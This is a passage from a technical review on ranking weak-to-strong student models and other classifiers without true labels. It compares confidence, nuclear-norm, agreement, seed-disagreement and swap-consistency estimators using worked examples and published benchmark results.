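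Camelyon17 is the most relevant task for weak-to-strong students, because it has only two answers and its models differ only in architecture and random seed. With 45 models, the rho of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the values for average confidence (0.19) and ATC (0.11) could easily be chance, but the nuclear norm's 0.77 could not. Class entropy alone reached 0.58, so part of the nuclear norm's success probably comes from detecting models that overuse one answer.

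Results on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial noise are consistent with this. Average confidence had a rho of 0.05, compared with 0.81 for class entropy and 0.94 for the nuclear norm. Noise can make a model assign most images to a few categories while remaining confident. Students tested on the same kind of data they were trained on may be less likely to fail this way, which would reduce the nuclear norm's advantage. A large domain adaptation benchmark, covered later, tests related scores.

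### Evidence from multimodal models

*Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024) ranks models that answer questions about images. It tests models from many families, including LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen2-VL, on nine benchmarks. The abstract gives the number of models as 47, but the text gives 45 in one place and 32 in another.

These models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the J tokens of an answer have probabilities p₁ to p_J, two measures of uncertainty are

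average negative log-likelihood = −(1/J) × Σ log p_j

maximum negative log-likelihood = the largest value of −log p_j

The second measure depends only on the least likely token. This can be an advantage on multiple-choice questions, where a model may write out the full answer after the option letter. Once it has chosen the letter, the remaining words are easy to predict, so they raise its average confidence. Two students could differ in average confidence only because one gives longer answers.

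Both measures had an average rho of 0.76 with accuracy, compared with 0.63 for ATC and 0.60 for ranking the models by their accuracy on another benchmark. The rho for the maximum version ranged from 0.49 on MMMU (college-level questions) to 0.94 on ChartQA (questions about charts). These are absolute values, so a correlation in the wrong direction would also count as a success. This probably makes little difference for the high values, but a developer has to know the direction in advance.

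Tu and colleagues also ranked 15 LLaVA models that differ in choices such as training data, extra fine-tuning and underlying language or vision model. Comparing such variants is closer to a developer's problem than comparing unrelated models. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, the models' accuracies differed by more than 20 points, and the maximum negative log-likelihood had a rho of 0.97. On AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about scientific diagrams, accuracies differed by only 4 points and rho was 0.29, compared with 0.91 over the full range of models.

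The range formula from earlier can explain part of this drop. If the errors were equally large on both benchmarks, a spread one fifth as wide would reduce a correlation of 0.97 to about 0.62. With only 15 models, the rest of the drop could be chance. But Tu and colleagues suggest it could also arise because changes to training can alter confidence a lot while barely affecting accuracy. This is the same problem as with P and Q. Tu and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately train a poor model to get a high rank.

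Neither *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* nor *Ranked from Within* compares students trained on a weaker model's labels. The average correlations they report come from varied collections of models and would probably be lower among students that differ only in loss function or stopping point.

### Choosing settings by variance

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) proposes a related way to choose hyperparameters without suitable labels. The aim is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether the model's answer is correct. However, the paper assumes that only easy questions are available for training. The model gets nearly all of these right, so the probe learns to predict success every time.

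Their solution is to make the model worse on purpose, either by randomly switching off parts of it (dropout) or by making it unlearn the easy questions. They train the probe on the weakened model and then apply it to the original. They try several levels of weakening, train a probe at each, and choose the level where the probe's predictions on easy questions have the largest variance. If a probe always predicts success, the variance is near zero, so a larger variance suggests that the probe has learned to distinguish between answers.

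Hager and colleagues checked this rule by comparing the standard deviation of each probe's predictions on 500 easy science questions with its Brier score on harder questions from GPQA. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes with a higher standard deviation clearly tended to have lower Brier scores. The final tests covered three models, two hard datasets and two kinds of probe, and the dropout probes selected by this rule beat ordinary probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

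Most of the gain came from correcting overconfidence. Llama was right on only 24.7% of the GPQA test questions. A probe that made its prediction before being given the answer had a Brier score of 0.719 without dropout and 0.267 with it, but predicting 50% for every question would have given a better score, 0.25. The dropout probes were worse than ordinary probes at telling right answers from wrong ones in six of the twelve cases. The variance rule seems to help find a probe with more realistic confidence, but not necessarily the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

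Hager and colleagues selected settings for probes and did not rank weak-to-strong students. Applying the rule directly to students' predictions would be risky. On a yes-or-no task with balanced predictions, the student with the largest variance also has the highest nuclear norm, so the rule would choose Q.

### Detecting collapse to one answer

A student can become very confident by giving nearly every item the same answer. If the developer knows the true share of "yes" answers, she can calculate a limit on such a student's accuracy:

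accuracy ≤ 1 − |student's share of "yes" answers − true share of "yes" answers|

This holds because every surplus "yes" is a mistake. On a balanced task, a student that answers "yes" to 95% of items can be at most 55% accurate. If that student is completely sure of every answer, it gets a perfect score on average confidence. Its IM score is 0.20, while student P's is at least 0.22, so IM ranks P higher. Its nuclear norm score is 0.85, which is higher than P's 0.82 if P is equally confident on every item. With only two possible answers, the nuclear norm can therefore rank a collapsed student above a much more accurate one.

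Class balance is misleading when the true answers are unbalanced. Suppose that 90% of the correct answers are "no". A perfect and fully confident student has an IM of 0.33 and a nuclear norm of 0.89. Another fully confident student answers every true "yes" item correctly but also wrongly answers "yes" to 40% of all items. It is only 60% accurate, but because half its answers are "yes", it gets the maximum scores of 0.69 and 1.

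This may be why class entropy and IM had negative correlations on iWildCam, where the classes are unbalanced. The nuclear norm's correlation was still 0.88 there, slightly below that of average confidence. In a separate test, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* used a single model and made ImageNet increasingly unbalanced. The nuclear norm and IM remained reliable until the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence was reliable throughout.

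The researchers suggest adapting scores like IM to the expected class shares instead of assuming equal ones. On a new task, a developer may have to estimate those shares from the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues recommend for their confidence loss when the classes are unbalanced. But if the teacher predicts "yes" too often, a score based on that estimate will favor students that do the same.

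Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in their experiments by removing examples from the larger class where necessary, which requires true labels. Forcing half the hardened answers to be "yes" usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. Simpler losses that just rewarded confident predictions gave negative results when the training data were highly unbalanced or without forcing the answers to balance. One likely reason is that a student can satisfy such a loss by always giving the more common answer.

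If the true shares are roughly known, a developer can use the limit on accuracy to reject collapsed students before ranking the rest. Passing this check is only weak evidence of quality. For example, when a task offers two options in random order, a student that always picks the first one has balanced predictions but an accuracy of 50%. The developer has to swap the options to catch this, as the next section describes.

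## Ranking by agreement among students and consistency of answers

A student that always picks the first of two options can look both confident and balanced. To catch it without true labels, a developer has to compare its answers with something else, such as other students' answers or its own answers to the same questions in a different form. Either comparison can reveal mistakes, but not those that appear in both sets of answers, and students of one teacher tend to share many mistakes.

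### Recovering accuracy from agreement

Under a strong assumption, agreement alone is enough to rank classifiers. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, consider yes-or-no classifiers whose answers are coded as +1 and −1. They measure each classifier by its balanced accuracy π, the average of its accuracy on true "yes" items and its accuracy on true "no" items. Let b be the share of true "yes" items minus the share of true "no" items. If two classifiers i and j make mistakes independently once the true answer is given, the covariance of their answers is

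covariance(i, j) = (1 − b²) × (2π_i − 1) × (2π_j − 1)

Each classifier contributes one factor, which is 0 if it guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. When both classifiers say "yes" half the time, the covariance is twice their agreement rate minus 1.

Suppose three such classifiers on a balanced task are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. The first agrees with the second on 74% of items and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The corresponding covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first classifier's two covariances and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The developer needs only the agreement rates for this calculation.

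For a larger group, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, write the factors as a vector

v = √(1 − b²) × (2π − 1)

so that the covariance of any two classifiers is the product of their entries in v. The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds each classifier's own variance and doesn't follow this pattern, so the developer replaces it with values that do. The leading eigenvector of the result is proportional to v, and sorting its entries ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy. She doesn't need to know b, because it scales every entry equally. On unbalanced tasks, however, the order by balanced accuracy can differ from the order by ordinary accuracy.

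The method can't distinguish v from −v, because classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% agree with each other exactly as often as the three above. Jaffe and colleagues therefore assume that more than half of the classifiers beat chance. This assumption seems safe for most students trained on weak labels.

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 independent classifiers on 600 items, with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%. The classifier with the largest entry was the best one at least 80% of the time, and the best one was among the top five more than 99% of the time. This test is easy because the accuracies vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. But a narrower spread alone should not hurt the method much. If many good classifiers err independently, their consensus is almost as good as true labels, and the developer can keep adding unlabeled items.

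Independence also justifies a simpler score, a student's average agreement with the others. If the students beat chance and each is as accurate on "yes" items as on "no" items, this score gives the same order as the eigenvector.

### Why students of one teacher break the method

Independence means that once the true answer is known, one student's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Students of the same teacher are unlikely to meet this condition, because if one repeats a mistake from the weak labels, the others probably do too.

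In a constructed example, a teacher is wrong on 20% of items. Three students copy all of its mistakes and make no others. A fourth student corrects half of the mistakes and adds none. The first three always agree with each other and agree with the fourth on 90% of items. The last column assumes that the true answers and the mistakes are each split evenly between "yes" and "no".

| Student | True accuracy | Average agreement with the others | Accuracy implied by the covariances |
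|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 80% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both methods rank the best student last. The covariances are 1 between the copiers and 0.8 between each copier and student 4. These values fit the product formula exactly, with factors of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, so the developer would see no sign that independence has failed. Three perfect students and a fourth with independent mistakes would have produced the same agreement rates.

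Parisi and colleagues studied something similar, which they call a cartel: a group of classifiers that imitate a shared set of target labels instead of the true ones. If only part of the group belongs to the cartel, the cartel adds a second pattern to the covariance matrix. In their simulations, the eigenvector still found the best classifier at least 80% of the time when a third of the group belonged to a cartel. The covariance between two cartel members depends on how well each matches the target labels, not the true labels. If every student imitates the same teacher, the whole group is a cartel, and the method ranks the students by how faithfully they copy the teacher.

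*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) extends the approach to several groups of classifiers, where the members of each group share a hidden variable that influences their answers. In the paper, the ordinary independent model is the special case with a single hidden variable that equals the truth. The extension could help a developer who trains students on labels from several teachers, if the teachers make different mistakes. It can't help much with only one teacher, because the students' answers can look the same whether the hidden variable is the truth or the teacher's labels.

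This can happen even if the students don't copy perfectly. Suppose that whether a student copies each of the teacher's mistakes is independent of whether the others do. If the others copy more than half of the mistakes, a student that copies fewer agrees less with them.

For example, suppose a teacher is 70% accurate and its students are right on 95% of the items it gets right. Most of the students copy 80% of its mistakes, which makes them 72.5% accurate. One copies only 60% and is 78.5% accurate. Two typical students agree on about 84% of items, but a typical student and the better one agree on only 80%, so agreement ranks the better student below the others. If typical students instead copied 30% of the mistakes, agreement would correctly rank a student that copied fewer above them.

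Burns and colleagues found students that corrected more than half of their teacher's mistakes in only a few of the most successful cases. Agreement among students may therefore be misleading in most of the settings they studied, at least when the candidates differ mainly in how much they copy the teacher. Agreement can still identify a student that makes many unusual mistakes on items the teacher gets right.

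### Shared mistakes among language models

Students can share mistakes because they come from the same base model, as well as because they train on the same weak labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a vision-language model and a text-only model from the Llama 3 series chose the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Those two models are closely related, much as students fine-tuned from one base model are. The study also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If this holds for students, agreement becomes less reliable for ranking them as they improve.

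*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern for language models that judge other systems' answers. The errors of the ten main judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, and the correlation was higher among accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

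Classifiers can make the same errors even when their training data differ. Parisi and colleagues trained 33 standard machine-learning algorithms on 17 real datasets, giving each algorithm a different subset of the labels. On datasets where some items were tightly clustered, many of the classifiers made identical errors.

Scoring models by their agreement with the majority can penalize the best model, as the results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) show. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model was 90.5% accurate, but a majority vote of 15 models was only 84.3% accurate, so the best model must have been right and the majority wrong on at least 6% of questions. Scoring by agreement would have counted all of these questions against the best model.

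Weighting judges by agreement has improved at least one ranking of language models. *CoEval* ranks models by the scores of a panel of judges, and gives more weight to judges that agree with the panel. For its thirteen models, this raised Spearman's rho from 0.88 to 0.92 and Kendall's tau from 0.76 to 0.82. Giving more weight to items that separate the models helped slightly more (rho 0.94), and nearly half the items ended up with almost no weight. When the researchers added a judge that scored at random, rho for the simple average fell to 0.85, but the full method gave that judge zero weight and stayed at 0.95.

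This is good evidence that agreement can detect a useless judge. But weighting by agreement would also reduce the influence of a judge that disagrees with the others because it is right more often.

### Disagreement between seeds

A developer can also compare students trained with the same configuration. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, 2021) trained image classifiers twice with the same settings but different random seeds. The share of unlabeled images on which the two runs disagreed was close to the error rate of a single run. This is surprising because two runs that make the same mistakes would never disagree.

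Calibration is the proposed explanation for why the disagreement rate between seeds matches their error rate. Suppose a developer trains many seeds on a yes-or-no task and looks at the items to which a share q of the seeds answers "yes". Two randomly chosen seeds disagree on such an item with probability 2q(1 − q). The seeds are calibrated as a group if the correct answer is "yes" for a share q of these items. A random seed then wrongly answers "no" on q(1 − q) of the items and wrongly answers "yes" on (1 − q)q of them, so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q). If 80% of seeds answer "yes", both rates are 32%.

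Jiang and colleagues prove that when calibration is imperfect, average disagreement and average error differ by at most the calibration error, measured over all possible answers. They tested this with 100 runs of ResNet18, an image network, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differed between runs | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initialization | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
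| Initialization only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Disagreement between runs trained on the same images was about 3 points too low. A developer who trains two seeds on one set of weak labels has the same setup. She could give each run a different half of the labels, but both halves would contain the teacher's systematic mistakes.

Kendall's tau between disagreement and error was generally above 0.85 across settings such as width, depth and batch size. Only some of these classifiers used data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which made a large difference to accuracy. Within either group, tau was only around 0.6, so about 80% of pairs were in the right order. That is still a strong result for a label-free estimator on fairly similar models.

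The calibration condition is hard to check because measuring calibration on a new dataset requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that a group's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an error estimate is most needed.

Weak-to-strong training gives a specific reason to expect poor calibration. If the teacher makes a systematic mistake, every seed may learn it, and the seeds will then be unanimous and wrong. Let s be the share of items on which this happens, and suppose the seeds are calibrated on the rest. Then

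average error = average disagreement + s

The estimate is too low by s, which probably varies between configurations because methods like the confidence loss are meant to reduce copying.

Suppose two plainly trained seeds disagree on 6% of items, and all seeds share the teacher's mistakes on another 18%, for an error of 24%. With a second method, the seeds disagree on 9% and share mistakes on 12%, for an error of 21%. Ranking by disagreement places the second method behind because its disagreement is 3 points higher, even though its error is 3 points lower.

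The same problem could affect the choice of when to stop training. If two runs gradually learn the same mistakes late in training, they may disagree less while their errors increase, so a developer who waits for the lowest disagreement would stop too late.

Even ordinary training leaves some mistakes that every run makes. All twelve HALDETECT runs were wrong on the same 1.8% of items, so comparing the runs with each other could not have revealed those mistakes.

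Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to solve this by making the comparison models disagree more. They train an ensemble and flag the items on which it mostly disagrees with the model being tested. They then give these items new labels that contradict the model's answers, train another ensemble on these items and the original data, and repeat. The estimated accuracy is the share of items not flagged in the final round.

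The guarantee requires an ensemble that is nearly always right where the tested model is right, and either right or divided where the tested model is wrong. On iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs, one version of the method cut the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier methods.

But the ensembles in this work learn from true labels. If a developer trained them on weak labels, both they and the student would learn the teacher's systematic mistakes, and the ensemble members would agree on wrong answers to the affected items. Ensembles with different base models or different teachers might do better, to the extent that their mistakes differ.

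### Consistency of a student's own answers

Consistency scores need only one student. The simplest way to compute one is to ask the student the same question several times and count how often its answer changes. This measures only the randomness in the student's output, so a deterministic classifier gets a perfect score however inaccurate it is.

Even for models that do vary, repeating an answer is weak evidence of its quality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two language models score a set of responses three times each, and compared their scores with the average of nine human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, and its scores had a linear correlation of 0.275 with the human ratings. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, at 92.3%, but had a higher correlation, 0.340. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, but both were much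 better at repeating their own scores than at matching the human ratings.

A more demanding test changes the question in a way that should change the answer predictably. When a student compares two replies, for example, the developer can swap their order. Let p be the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and p_swapped the probability it gives to the first reply after the swap. A student that ignores position has p = 1 − p_swapped. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's own account of its automated research experiment, describe a method that uses the following score as a training objective:

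swap-consistency score = (1 − |p − (1 − p_swapped)|) × |2p − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. Without the confidence factor, a student that always answers 0.5 would get a perfect score. The table gives the score for one pair of replies in which the first reply is truly better.

| Student's behavior | p | p_swapped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
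| Less confident and right | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always prefers the first reply | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Unlike confidence and class balance, the score identifies the student that always prefers the first reply. But it can't distinguish the first row from the last, because a student that has learned a systematic mistake, such as preferring longer replies, makes the same mistake whichever reply comes first.

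The confidence factor also brings back the problem with students P and Q from the previous section. If both are perfectly consistent, P scores 0.64 with an average confidence of 82%, and Q scores 0.86 with 93%, even though Q is less accurate. Inconsistency could reduce Q's score by a quarter and it would still match P's.

To avoid this, the developer can ignore confidence and count how often the student changes its preferred reply after the swap. Each time it does, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Let f be the share of pairs on which this happens and w the share on which the student is wrong in both orders. Its accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is

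accuracy = 1 − f/2 − w

The developer can measure f but not w, which plays the same role here as s does for seeds. Differences in w probably also depend on the configuration. A student trained on both orders of every pair will probably have a lower f than one that wasn't, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes overall.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this kind of inconsistency ranks language models. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. Each model's score is the share of pairs on which its two verdicts contradict each other, including cases where it declares a tie in only one order. Models with more contradictions also made more errors on two labeled benchmarks. Spearman's rho was 0.80 on LLMBar, whose difficult items pair a correct reply with a wrong one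 that looks appealing, and 0.89 on RewardBench 2.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether each model's verdicts formed a coherent order. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong. For each model, they calculated the minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to remove all such contradictions. The model must have made at least that many errors. This score ranked the models almost as well, with rho values of 0.79 and 0.88.

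These correlations are too high to be due to chance, but they again come from a wide range of models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the six answers came from models of varying quality, contradictions occurred on 7% of pairs for the most consistent model and 28% for the least consistent.

Qwen3-4B contradicted itself less often than GPT-5-Chat and Qwen3-30B, a larger model from its own family. This was true both for answers of varying quality and for a harder set in which all six answers came from one model. Qwen3-4B is unlikely to be the best judge of the three, so consistency probably also reflects traits other than judging ability.

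The study's fine-tuned judges are more like a developer's candidates, because several share a base model. On the harder set, Qwen2.5-3B contradicted itself on 69% of pairs, while one judge fine-tuned from it did so on 49% and another on 76%. The training recipe can evidently change consistency greatly. However, the reported correlations cover only the thirteen general-purpose models, so they don't establish that accuracy changed with it.

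The formula for accuracy implies that a student that changes its preference on 60% of pairs when the answers are swapped can't be more than 70% accurate, whatever w is. A developer could safely use this limit to reject a checkpoint that has collapsed into choosing by position. The limit is much less informative for good students. A student that changes its preference on 4% of pairs and is wrong in both orders on 14% is 84% accurate, while one that changes its preference on 10% and is wrong in both orders on 8% is 87% accurate. Their limits are 98% and 95%, so ranking by the limit would put the less accurate student first.

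## Comparisons of estimators against held-back labels

Every family of estimators ranks some sets of students well and others in reverse. Constructed examples show how this can happen, but not how often it happens with real students. To find out how often, researchers would have to compute estimators from several families for the same students and compare each ranking with the one given by held-back labels.

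A limited search found no published study that compares several estimators against held-back labels for weak-to-strong training. Li and Cai cite the misfit rule and the representation-overlap score in their related-work section, but each comes from a paper that tested it alone. Researchers in neighboring fields have compared several estimators on the same models. How far their results carry over is easier to judge once we know what a direct audit would involve.

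### An audit in seven steps

1. Fix the grid of configurations before training any of them. Two teachers, five methods, three hyperparameter settings and four seeds make 120 runs per task, and saving ten checkpoints per run gives 1,200 candidates. Report results with and without the runs that collapse, because a few very bad students widen the accuracy spread and make almost any estimator look good.
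2. Compute every score before opening the held-back labels. Write down each score's settings and its direction, meaning whether a higher value should indicate a better student.
3. Calculate rank correlations within each task, since pooling tasks can distort them. Do this separately for methods, checkpoints, hyperparameter settings and teachers. To rank methods, for example, hold the teacher fixed and average over seeds.
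4. Bootstrap over items and seeds: draw both at random with replacement, recompute all the results, and repeat this many times to see how much they vary. Use the same drawn items for every student, so that luck they share still cancels out. Draw whole runs rather than single checkpoints, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other.
5. Report selection regret beside rank correlation.
6. Compare the estimator's pick with a random pick, the last checkpoint and the student with the highest accuracy on weak labels.
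7. Test the winning estimator on new tasks without changing its settings.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of checkpoints. With ten configurations to rank, the rho of an estimator unrelated to accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/3 on a single task and about 0.07 when averaged over 20 tasks. An average rho of 0.2 would be clearly better than chance, but two estimators would need to differ by about 0.2 for the audit to separate them. A smaller difference would be enough if they tend to misrank the same students.

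A full audit of 20 tasks with 120 runs each would require 2,400 runs. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a student with 4 billion parameters in less than two hours, so the audit would take under 4,800 hours on similar hardware. A large lab could run all of it, and a university group could do fewer runs.

Using fewer seeds would make the results hard to interpret. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) evaluates checkpoint and hyperparameter selection separately, as step 3 recommends, but it has only three independent trials for hyperparameters and therefore describes those intervals as only descriptive. Three seeds drawn with replacement can form only ten different samples, ignoring order, so a bootstrap over them gives a very coarse estimate of uncertainty.

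Every run should continue to its planned end, even if an estimator would have stopped it earlier, because a criterion that ranks checkpoints well can still stop a run before the best one appears. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to choose checkpoints using labeled validation data, on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When training ran to the end, choosing by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often did at least as well as choosing by a validation loss. When the same criterion also stopped training after several epochs without improvement, the order of the criteria changed substantially, and choosing by the metric could leave a larger gap to the best checkpoint. If researchers save all the checkpoints from a full run, they can simulate any stopping rule afterwards.

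*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three test accuracies that are useful for comparing ways to choose a checkpoint: the best at any epoch, the average over the last few epochs, and the accuracy at the epoch where accuracy on noisy validation labels peaks. The first minus the third is the regret from trusting noisy labels, and the third minus the second is the gain over training to the end. A weak-to-strong audit would add the test accuracy of the checkpoint that each label-free estimator picks.

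The best measured accuracy in a large grid is partly due to luck, which inflates every regret. This doesn't affect comparisons between selection rules, because the difference between two regrets is the difference in accuracy between the two students picked.

### A million checkpoints from domain adaptation

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) reports a much larger comparison in a related field. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a model learns from labeled images of one kind (the source), such as product photos, and has to classify unlabeled images of another kind (the target), such as clip art. As in weak-to-strong training, developers have to choose among algorithms, settings and checkpoints without target labels.

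Musgrave and colleagues trained models with ten algorithms, using 100 random hyperparameter settings for each, and saved 20 checkpoints per run. They did this for 31 source-target pairs, and ran 19 of the pairs twice, using a different layer of the network each time. This gave 1,000,000 checkpoints, which they ranked with 35 variants of eight kinds of score.

The measure of success was a weighted version of Spearman's rho. Each checkpoint has a rank by score and a rank by true accuracy, both expressed as a fraction of the highest rank. Its weight is the square of the larger fraction, so a checkpoint at the top of either list has a weight of 1, and one halfway up both lists has a weight of 1/4. This heavily penalizes a score that puts bad checkpoints at the top.

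The weighting can greatly change how well an estimator appears to rank checkpoints. In one of the paper's examples, a confidence score based on entropy had an ordinary rho of 0.85 but a weighted rho of only 0.25, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had roughly the same score. In another, a clustering score had an ordinary rho of 0.59 and a weighted rho of 0, because the least accurate checkpoints had the highest scores.

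The table shows the average weighted rho for seven of the variants, with checkpoints from all ten algorithms ranked together within each task. It omits the handwritten-digit task, which Musgrave and colleagues treat as an outlier.

| Score | What it measures | Office31 and OfficeHome (18 tasks) | DomainNet126 (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation accuracy | Accuracy on labeled source images | 0.87 | 0.76 |
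| DEVN | Loss on labeled source images, with more weight on those that resemble the target | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| ClassAMI, source and target | How well predictions match clusters in the model's features | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| ClassAMI, target only | The same, without source images | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| Nuclear norm, target only | Confidence and spread of predictions | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Entropy, target only | Confidence of predictions | 0.44 | 0.65 |
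| SND, target only | How close each image's features are to many others | −0.86 | −0.92 |

Accuracy on source validation images, the simplest score, had the highest average correlation on Office31 and OfficeHome. It was also the best score for six of the ten algorithms. Its correlation on individual tasks ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 on those two datasets and from 0.64 to 0.90 on DomainNet126, where the nuclear norm did better.

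Two clustering scores have negative correlations in the table. For SND (soft neighborhood density), the correlations are negative for all nine variants on all 30 tasks. Musgrave and colleagues point out that a model can get a high SND score by mapping all the target images into a single cluster, which makes it useless as a classifier. ClassAMI has a negative average correlation only when the score is computed from target images alone.

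A developer can't simply reverse a score that tends to rank worse checkpoints higher, because she would need labels to discover that it does, and whether it does can depend on the training method. Target-only ClassAMI averaged −0.21 over the Office31 and OfficeHome tasks, but 0.65 on the same tasks for checkpoints trained with the MMD algorithm.

The nuclear norm's results also varied between algorithms. On those 18 tasks, the target-only version averaged 0.92 for ATDOC, which trains the model on its own predicted labels, but only 0.43 for an algorithm that trains the model to maximize the nuclear norm itself. This resembles the problem with confidence scores and the confidence loss, where training raises the score whether or not it improves accuracy. But that can't fully explain the low average, because MMD, which doesn't optimize the nuclear norm, averaged 0.40.

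Small implementation details also mattered. DEVN differs from an older score, DEV, only in how it normalizes the weights on source images. On Office31 and OfficeHome, the DEVN variant in the table averaged 0.81, while the corresponding DEV variant averaged −0.03.

### A good ranking with a bad first choice

Musgrave and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing runs with a score instead of labels. For each algorithm, they took the score with the highest average correlation and selected the five runs it ranked highest. These runs were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than the five best runs according to true labels. A developer without labels would probably lose more, because the study used target labels to choose the score for each algorithm.

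On DomainNet126, selecting by source validation accuracy chose the model from before any adaptation for all six algorithms it was paired with. This lost about 7 points of accuracy with DANN, which was everything that adaptation could have gained. With BSP it lost about 2 points, even though source validation accuracy had an average weighted rho of 0.96 for BSP's checkpoints. A correlation weighted toward the top of the list can still be high when the top candidate is wrong, so an audit should report regret as well.

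The mistake happens because the unadapted model is specialized for source images. Adapting it to the target tends to lower its source accuracy somewhat, so ranking by source accuracy favors the model that has adapted least. Accuracy on weak labels has a similar flaw, since a perfect copy of the teacher scores highest.

### What takes the place of labeled source data?

The weak labels available to weak-to-strong developers are only a partial counterpart to labeled source images. They are for the right items rather than a different kind of image, but unlike source labels, some of them are wrong, often systematically. The strong results for source validation accuracy are therefore not evidence that accuracy on weak labels would rank students well.

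A closer counterpart would be a set of true labels for easier questions, which people can answer reliably. A developer could rank her students by their accuracy on these questions and hope that the order holds for harder ones. In most experiments, the teacher's labeled training data come from the same distribution as the test items, so using them for selection would amount to having true labels. In the future situation that the experiments imitate, reliable labels might exist only for much easier questions.

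The order of models on one dataset may not hold on another. In *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) took 280 person re-identification models trained on one dataset and tried to rank them on another. Person re-identification means finding photos of the same person taken by different cameras. Accuracy on validation images from the training dataset had a rho of only 0.32 with accuracy on the new dataset, and the model with the highest validation accuracy was 5.5 points below the best in mean average precision, a measure of search quality. Accuracy on three other labeled datasets gave rho values of 0.53, 0.78 and 0.82.

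Sun and colleagues found that a labeled dataset tends to rank models better if its images resemble those of the new environment. They suggest that the training dataset ranked models poorly partly because some models had overfitted to it. If this also holds for language tasks, a developer with several labeled tasks should rank her students on the one most like the new task, and be wary of data from the students' training distribution.

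Some of the other scores in the benchmark can't be transferred either. ClassAMI can be calculated without labels, but it ranked models well only when source images were included. The models had been trained on those images with correct labels, so their predictions on them were probably mostly right. Students trained on weak labels may have no comparable set of inputs. The most relevant rows for them are target-only entropy and nuclear norm, which average between 0.44 and 0.83.

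Even these values are probably too high for students that resemble each other, because accuracy varied widely in the benchmark. Its learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and Musgrave and colleagues ranked ten algorithms together. The million checkpoints also cover only 30 tasks from three datasets, which limits the evidence.

### Selection when labels are randomly wrong

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compares a label-free score directly with accuracy on noisy labels. A weak-to-strong developer faces a similar choice, although the study concerns ordinary label noise rather than a weaker model's labels.

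The study deals with models that fit all their training labels, including the wrong ones, so training error can't rank them. Nikolaou's score, expressed information, measures how much a model's prediction on a new input depends on which examples it was trained on. Formally, it is the entropy of that prediction when the training sample changes at random.

One can estimate the score by splitting the training data into two halves, training a copy of each candidate on each half, and comparing the two copies' predictions on unlabeled inputs. The entropy at an input is 0 if the copies agree and 1 bit if they don't, so the score is essentially their disagreement rate. The halves must not overlap, because copies trained on the same wrong labels would make some of the same mistakes and appear too stable.

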